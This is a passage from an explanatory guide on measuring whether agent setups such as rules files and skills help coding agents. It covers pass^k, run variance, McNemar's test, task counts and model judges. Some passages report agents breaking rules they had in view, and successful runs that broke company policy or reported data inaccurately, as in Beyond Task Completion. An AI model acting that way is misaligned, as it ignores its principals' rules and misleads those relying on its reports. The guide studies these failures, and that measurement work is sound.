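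They calculate pass^k for each task from m runs, of which c succeeded, and then average over the tasks:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If four of five runs succeeded, 4 of the 10 possible sets of three runs contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 0.4.

The formula for rules assumes that breaches are independent, but they often cluster, as they did in ANCHOR. Counting the runs with no breaches is therefore better than calculating their share from the average.

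### How much identical runs differ

Bjarnason and colleagues ran three models in two harnesses at two temperature settings, which control how randomly the model picks each token. They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The success rate differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst of ten identical runs. Setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation.

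Runs usually diverged within the first 1% of their text. In one pair, the model wrote the same 93 tokens and then continued with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. In the first run it looked in a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while in the second it searched the whole folder and solved the task.

These models are well behind current ones, and the spread may differ for other agents. But if a setup is tested with one run and compared with one run without it, a gain of two or three points is weak evidence for any agent whose spread hasn't been measured. Reporting the best run is worse. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), Opus and Qwen models both had a best score of 0.80 on an expense task, but Qwen could not reproduce it reliably.

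### Running the comparison

1. Write down the outcome, the smallest difference that would justify keeping the setup, and the rule for deciding. In the survey project, the outcome might be that the agent kept every rule in all five runs of a task.
2. Fix the versions of the model and harness, along with the prompts, tools, permissions and starting files. If the provider offers no fixed model version, record the dates and run all conditions in the same period.
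3. Choose tasks that the agent sometimes fails, and leave out the ones used to write the setup. If trial runs helped to select the tasks, don't count those runs in the result.
4. Run each task without the setup, with it, and with irrelevant text of equal length, the control that Yang and Fan used for skills. The difference between the last two conditions shows what the setup's content contributes. Mix the conditions in one queue so that a slow server or a bad afternoon affects them all.
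5. Run every condition at least three times per task, which Jarmak calls a workable minimum. Five runs are better for measuring consistency.
6. Score with scripts where possible, and test the scripts first. Nguyen (2026), in *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, graded 580 coding tasks with the correct fix and again with no fix at all. One task passed with no fix, so Nguyen removed it.
7. Record the time and the tokens for every call, including failed attempts and subagents. Keep token counts as well as money, because prices change.
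8. Compare the conditions task by task and include every task in the main result.

Dropping the worst tasks after seeing the results can make an ineffective setup much more likely to be approved. In Nguyen's simulations of a setup with no effect, a strict decision rule on a panel of 72 tasks led to wrongful approval at most 1.9% of the time. The rate rose to about 32% when the simulated researcher dropped tasks this way.

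A task where the agent never opened the skill still counts when the question is whether installing the skill helps, but it provides no evidence about how good the results are when the agent uses it. In one of Jarmak's candidate tasks, for example, an agent worked for 41 turns without using the tool under test. An analyst can report results with and without such tasks, provided the rule for leaving tasks out was set in advance.

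A setup that wins a comparison of several versions needs another test on new tasks, because it won partly by luck. Three of Nguyen's changes to a small Gemma 4 agent came out ahead in their first trials, by 1.0 to 6.2 points. On new tasks, the differences were −0.35, −0.39 and +4.10 points, and none of the changes met the standard set beforehand.

### How many tasks a comparison needs

When each task has a yes-or-no result under both conditions, only the tasks whose result changes, called discordant pairs, provide information about the difference. In another of Nguyen's comparisons, two versions of a larger Gemma 4 agent solved 37 and 44 of the same 70 tasks. The second version solved ten tasks that the first had failed, and failed three that the first had solved. If neither version were better, each of these 13 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven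 would occur 9% of the time.

This calculation is the exact form of McNemar's test. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* finds that the exact form misses more real differences than the "mid-p" form, which counts only half the probability of the observed split. Here the mid-p value is about 6%, so the result is still inconclusive.

The number of tasks needed to detect a difference is roughly

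n = (1.96√p + 0.84√(p − d²))² / d².

- n is the number of tasks, each giving one outcome with the setup and one without.
- d is the true difference to detect, as a proportion. It equals the share of tasks gained minus the share lost.
- p is the share of tasks whose outcome changes in either direction, so it equals the share gained plus the share lost.
- 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5% when there is no difference.
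- 0.84 sets the power at 80%, meaning that the test detects a real difference of size d four times out of five.

This formula comes from a 1987 paper by Connor, according to the statistics site Zarathu. Stata's *power pairedproportions* command, which handles the same problem, defaults to a 5% significance level and 80% power.

Suppose the setup turns 15% of tasks from failure to success and 5% from success to failure. Then d = 0.10 and p = 0.20, and

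n = (1.96 × 0.447 + 0.84 × 0.436)² / 0.01 ≈ 155.

| Difference to detect | 10% of tasks change | 20% change | 30% change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 312 | 625 | 939 |
| 10 points | 77 | 155 | 233 |
| 20 points | Impossible | 37 | 57 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many tasks. The share of tasks whose result changes has to be estimated from a pilot or a similar study. In Nguyen's comparison, the result changed on 13 of 70 tasks (19%), and the observed difference was 10 points. Reliably detecting a difference of that size would have taken about 143 tasks, twice as many as Nguyen had.

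The outcome can be whether the agent kept every rule in all five runs of a task, which tests consistency more directly than success in a single run. With 155 tasks, five runs each and three conditions, the test requires 2,325 runs.

The formula also assumes that the tasks are independent. Ten questions about survey.csv share a codebook and its traps, so they provide less information than ten unrelated questions. This is why Nguyen's decision rule treats each repository as a group. The problem doesn't always arise, since *OpenGameEval* (2026) found almost no correlation between tasks set in the same game world.

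### More tasks or more repeats

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* found no clear effect of instruction files and used simulation to estimate what differences its design could have detected. With 17 tasks and three runs per condition, the design had only a 57% chance of detecting even a 30-point difference. Detecting a 10-point difference with 80% power would take about 120 to 200 tasks.

Khatri concludes that extra repeats barely help, but that overstates the case. Going from three repeats to ten raised the chance of detecting a 15-point difference from 13% to 58%. The better argument for more tasks comes from how the uncertainty adds up. The standard error of the average difference is

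√((τ² + 2σ²/m) / n),

where n is the number of tasks and m the number of runs per task in each condition. τ is the standard deviation of the setup's true effect from task to task, and σ² is the average variance between runs of the same task. Adding tasks shrinks both terms, while adding repeats shrinks only the second. No number of repeats can show how the setup would do on tasks that nobody tried.

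Suppose τ = 0.2, σ² = 0.1 and the user can do 300 runs per condition. The smallest difference detectable with 80% power is 2.80 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84). *Science Prediction Universe* (2026) uses the same multiplier for graded scores.

| Use of 300 runs per condition | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|
| 300 tasks, one run each | 7.9 points |
| 100 tasks, three runs each | 9.1 points |
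| 30 tasks, ten runs each | 12.5 points |

Running each task once is the most efficient way to compare average success, but it doesn't measure consistency. Running 100 tasks three times each estimates the average with little loss of precision and also shows which tasks have varying results.

Published estimates are similar. *OpenGameEval* could detect a difference of about 9 points between a typical pair of models with 84 tasks. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) gives an expected detectable difference of 8 to 10 points with 144 tasks, two starting states per task and three runs of each. An earlier draft of that plan gave 4 to 5 points, which did not follow from its own formula.

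### Tasks that can show a difference

A task that the agent always fails or always passes adds to the cost of a test but can reveal only a very large effect. When Nguyen ran the small Gemma 4 agent eight times on each of 128 tasks, it failed 83 every time and passed ten every time, so all the variation between runs came from the other 35.

Tasks that are borderline for one agent may not be for another. These are two of Khatri's tasks from the same repository, with the three conditions combined:

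| Task | Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | Codex, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| pdm 3790 | 4 of 9 runs passed | 0 of 9 |
| pdm 3769 | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 |

Over the 15 tasks that both agents attempted, their pass rates had a rank correlation of 0.75, so tasks that are hard for one agent are mostly hard for the other. The agents have less in common in which tasks can reveal an effect. Khatri screened 84 candidate tasks with Codex to find borderline ones, and a user of Claude Code would have to repeat the screening. A result from borderline tasks also applies only to such tasks, and the average gain across ordinary work will usually be smaller.

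### What ten tasks can still show

With ten tasks and one outcome per task in each condition, at least six tasks must improve with the setup and none get worse for the difference to be significant at the 5% level, and few setups improve success that much.

But how often the agent follows a particular rule can change that much. If the agent writes exclusions.csv on one task out of ten without the setup and on nine with it, and no task gets worse, the exact test gives p = 0.008. Seeing no breaches is weaker evidence, because after ten runs without one, the true rate could still be as high as 26%.

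Reading the runs can also show where a setup failed, which the success rate does not:

| What the run shows | What to change |
|---|---|
| The harness never loaded the rule, or the agent never opened the skill | The file's location or the skill's description |
| The agent had the rule in view and broke it | The wording, or add a check outside the model |
| The agent followed the rule and got a worse result | The rule itself |
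| The agent made a mistake that no rule covers | Add a rule only if the mistake is likely to recur |

One run is enough to prove that a failure can happen. Jarmak suggests starting with five to ten finished tasks whose starting state can be restored and whose results a program can check. For the survey, these might include a table with a second missing-value code and a request that needs the weights.

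It is much harder to tell from reading which step caused a wrong result. In *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (August 2026), He, Shi and colleagues tested this on runs in which an agent had to find the files relevant to a bug. They distinguish three questions that people often treat as one: what the agent will do next, how uncertain the task's outcome is, and whether a particular step changed the outcome.

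They restarted 38 runs from a total of 190 points, eight times from each point. How much the outcome varied depended mostly on the task, which explained 64% of the remaining differences in variability, compared with about 20% expected by chance. The position of the step explained almost none. None of the 190 estimated step effects remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Individual steps may still matter, but nearly 13 hours of replays were not enough to identify which ones do.

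An analyst can therefore trust the claim that the agent dropped 840 rows without listing them more than the claim that the run failed because of step 12. To test the second claim, the analyst would have to restart the agent many times from just before step 12, with and without a change to that step.

### Scores that mislead

Model judges make the causal question even harder to answer. He et al. asked a judge to pick the step most to blame and varied only whether it could see what happened afterwards. When it could see the whole run, the judge blamed a later step than it otherwise did in 59 of 70 runs, and the average shift was about half the run's length. Two other judges showed the same shift on a smaller set. Showing a judge only the run up to the step in question avoids this bias, but the judge can still be wrong for other reasons.

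Agreement between judges is poor evidence that they are right. Two judges that pass everything agree completely and detect nothing, as Jarmak points out. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

If two judges each pass 90 of 100 runs and agree on 90, chance would produce 82% agreement, so κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18 ≈ 0.44. A judge is worth testing before use on some runs with known breaches, such as a copy of the survey project with ten rows deleted from exclusions.csv.

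Step counts can mislead when harnesses define a step differently. Codex reported one "turn" for each of Khatri's sessions, however much work it did. A filter based on turns therefore discarded eight demanding tasks as trivial, though each had taken 18 to 51 tool calls. Tool calls, time and output tokens are safer for comparing harnesses, although the way tokens are counted also differs between models.

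A success rate can also hide broken rules, as in the example of the missing exclusion log at the start. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, measured this on customer-service tasks with GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3. Between 27% and 78% of the successful runs violated at least one of six requirements, such as following company policy or reporting data accurately. When the researchers excluded those runs, the share of tasks that succeeded in all four attempts fell from 18–58% to 2–24%.

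GPT-5 judged whether runs met most of these requirements, including its own runs. If it wrongly reported a breach in 5% of checks, it would reject about 26% of clean runs over six checks. The true share of flawed successes may be lower, but the result is still a good reason to report success, adherence and the combination of both separately.

### After a model upgrade

A new model may already do what an old rule requires, or it may follow a bad rule more faithfully than the previous model did. Jarmak recommends rerunning a fixed set of tasks whenever the model, prompt, tools or harness changes. This is engineering advice, since no study has measured how much retesting helps, but it takes little effort once the tasks and scripts exist.

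The new model should run the tasks both with and without the setup. If it runs them only with the setup, a good result could have come from either the setup or the better model.

| New model without the setup | New model with the setup | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks the rules | Keeps them | Keep the setup |
| Keeps the rules | Keeps them | Remove what is no longer needed, except protection against rare, serious errors |
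| Does well | Does worse | Find the rule responsible and remove or rewrite it |
| Breaks the rules | Breaks them | Rewrite the rules or enforce them outside the model |

A small test misses most real differences, so failing to detect one is not enough to justify removing a setup. A safer method is to decide in advance how large a loss would be acceptable, say 5 points, and calculate a 95% interval for the change. If the interval includes larger losses, the result is inconclusive. Khatri's data could rule out only differences of more than 10 points for Claude Code and 15 for Codex, which would be too coarse for a 5-point limit.

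The task set also needs renewing if the new model passes every task in both conditions, because the old tasks can still show that the setup does harm but can no longer show that it improves the success rate. The user has to find harder tasks and keep a few of the old ones so that results from before and after the change remain comparable.
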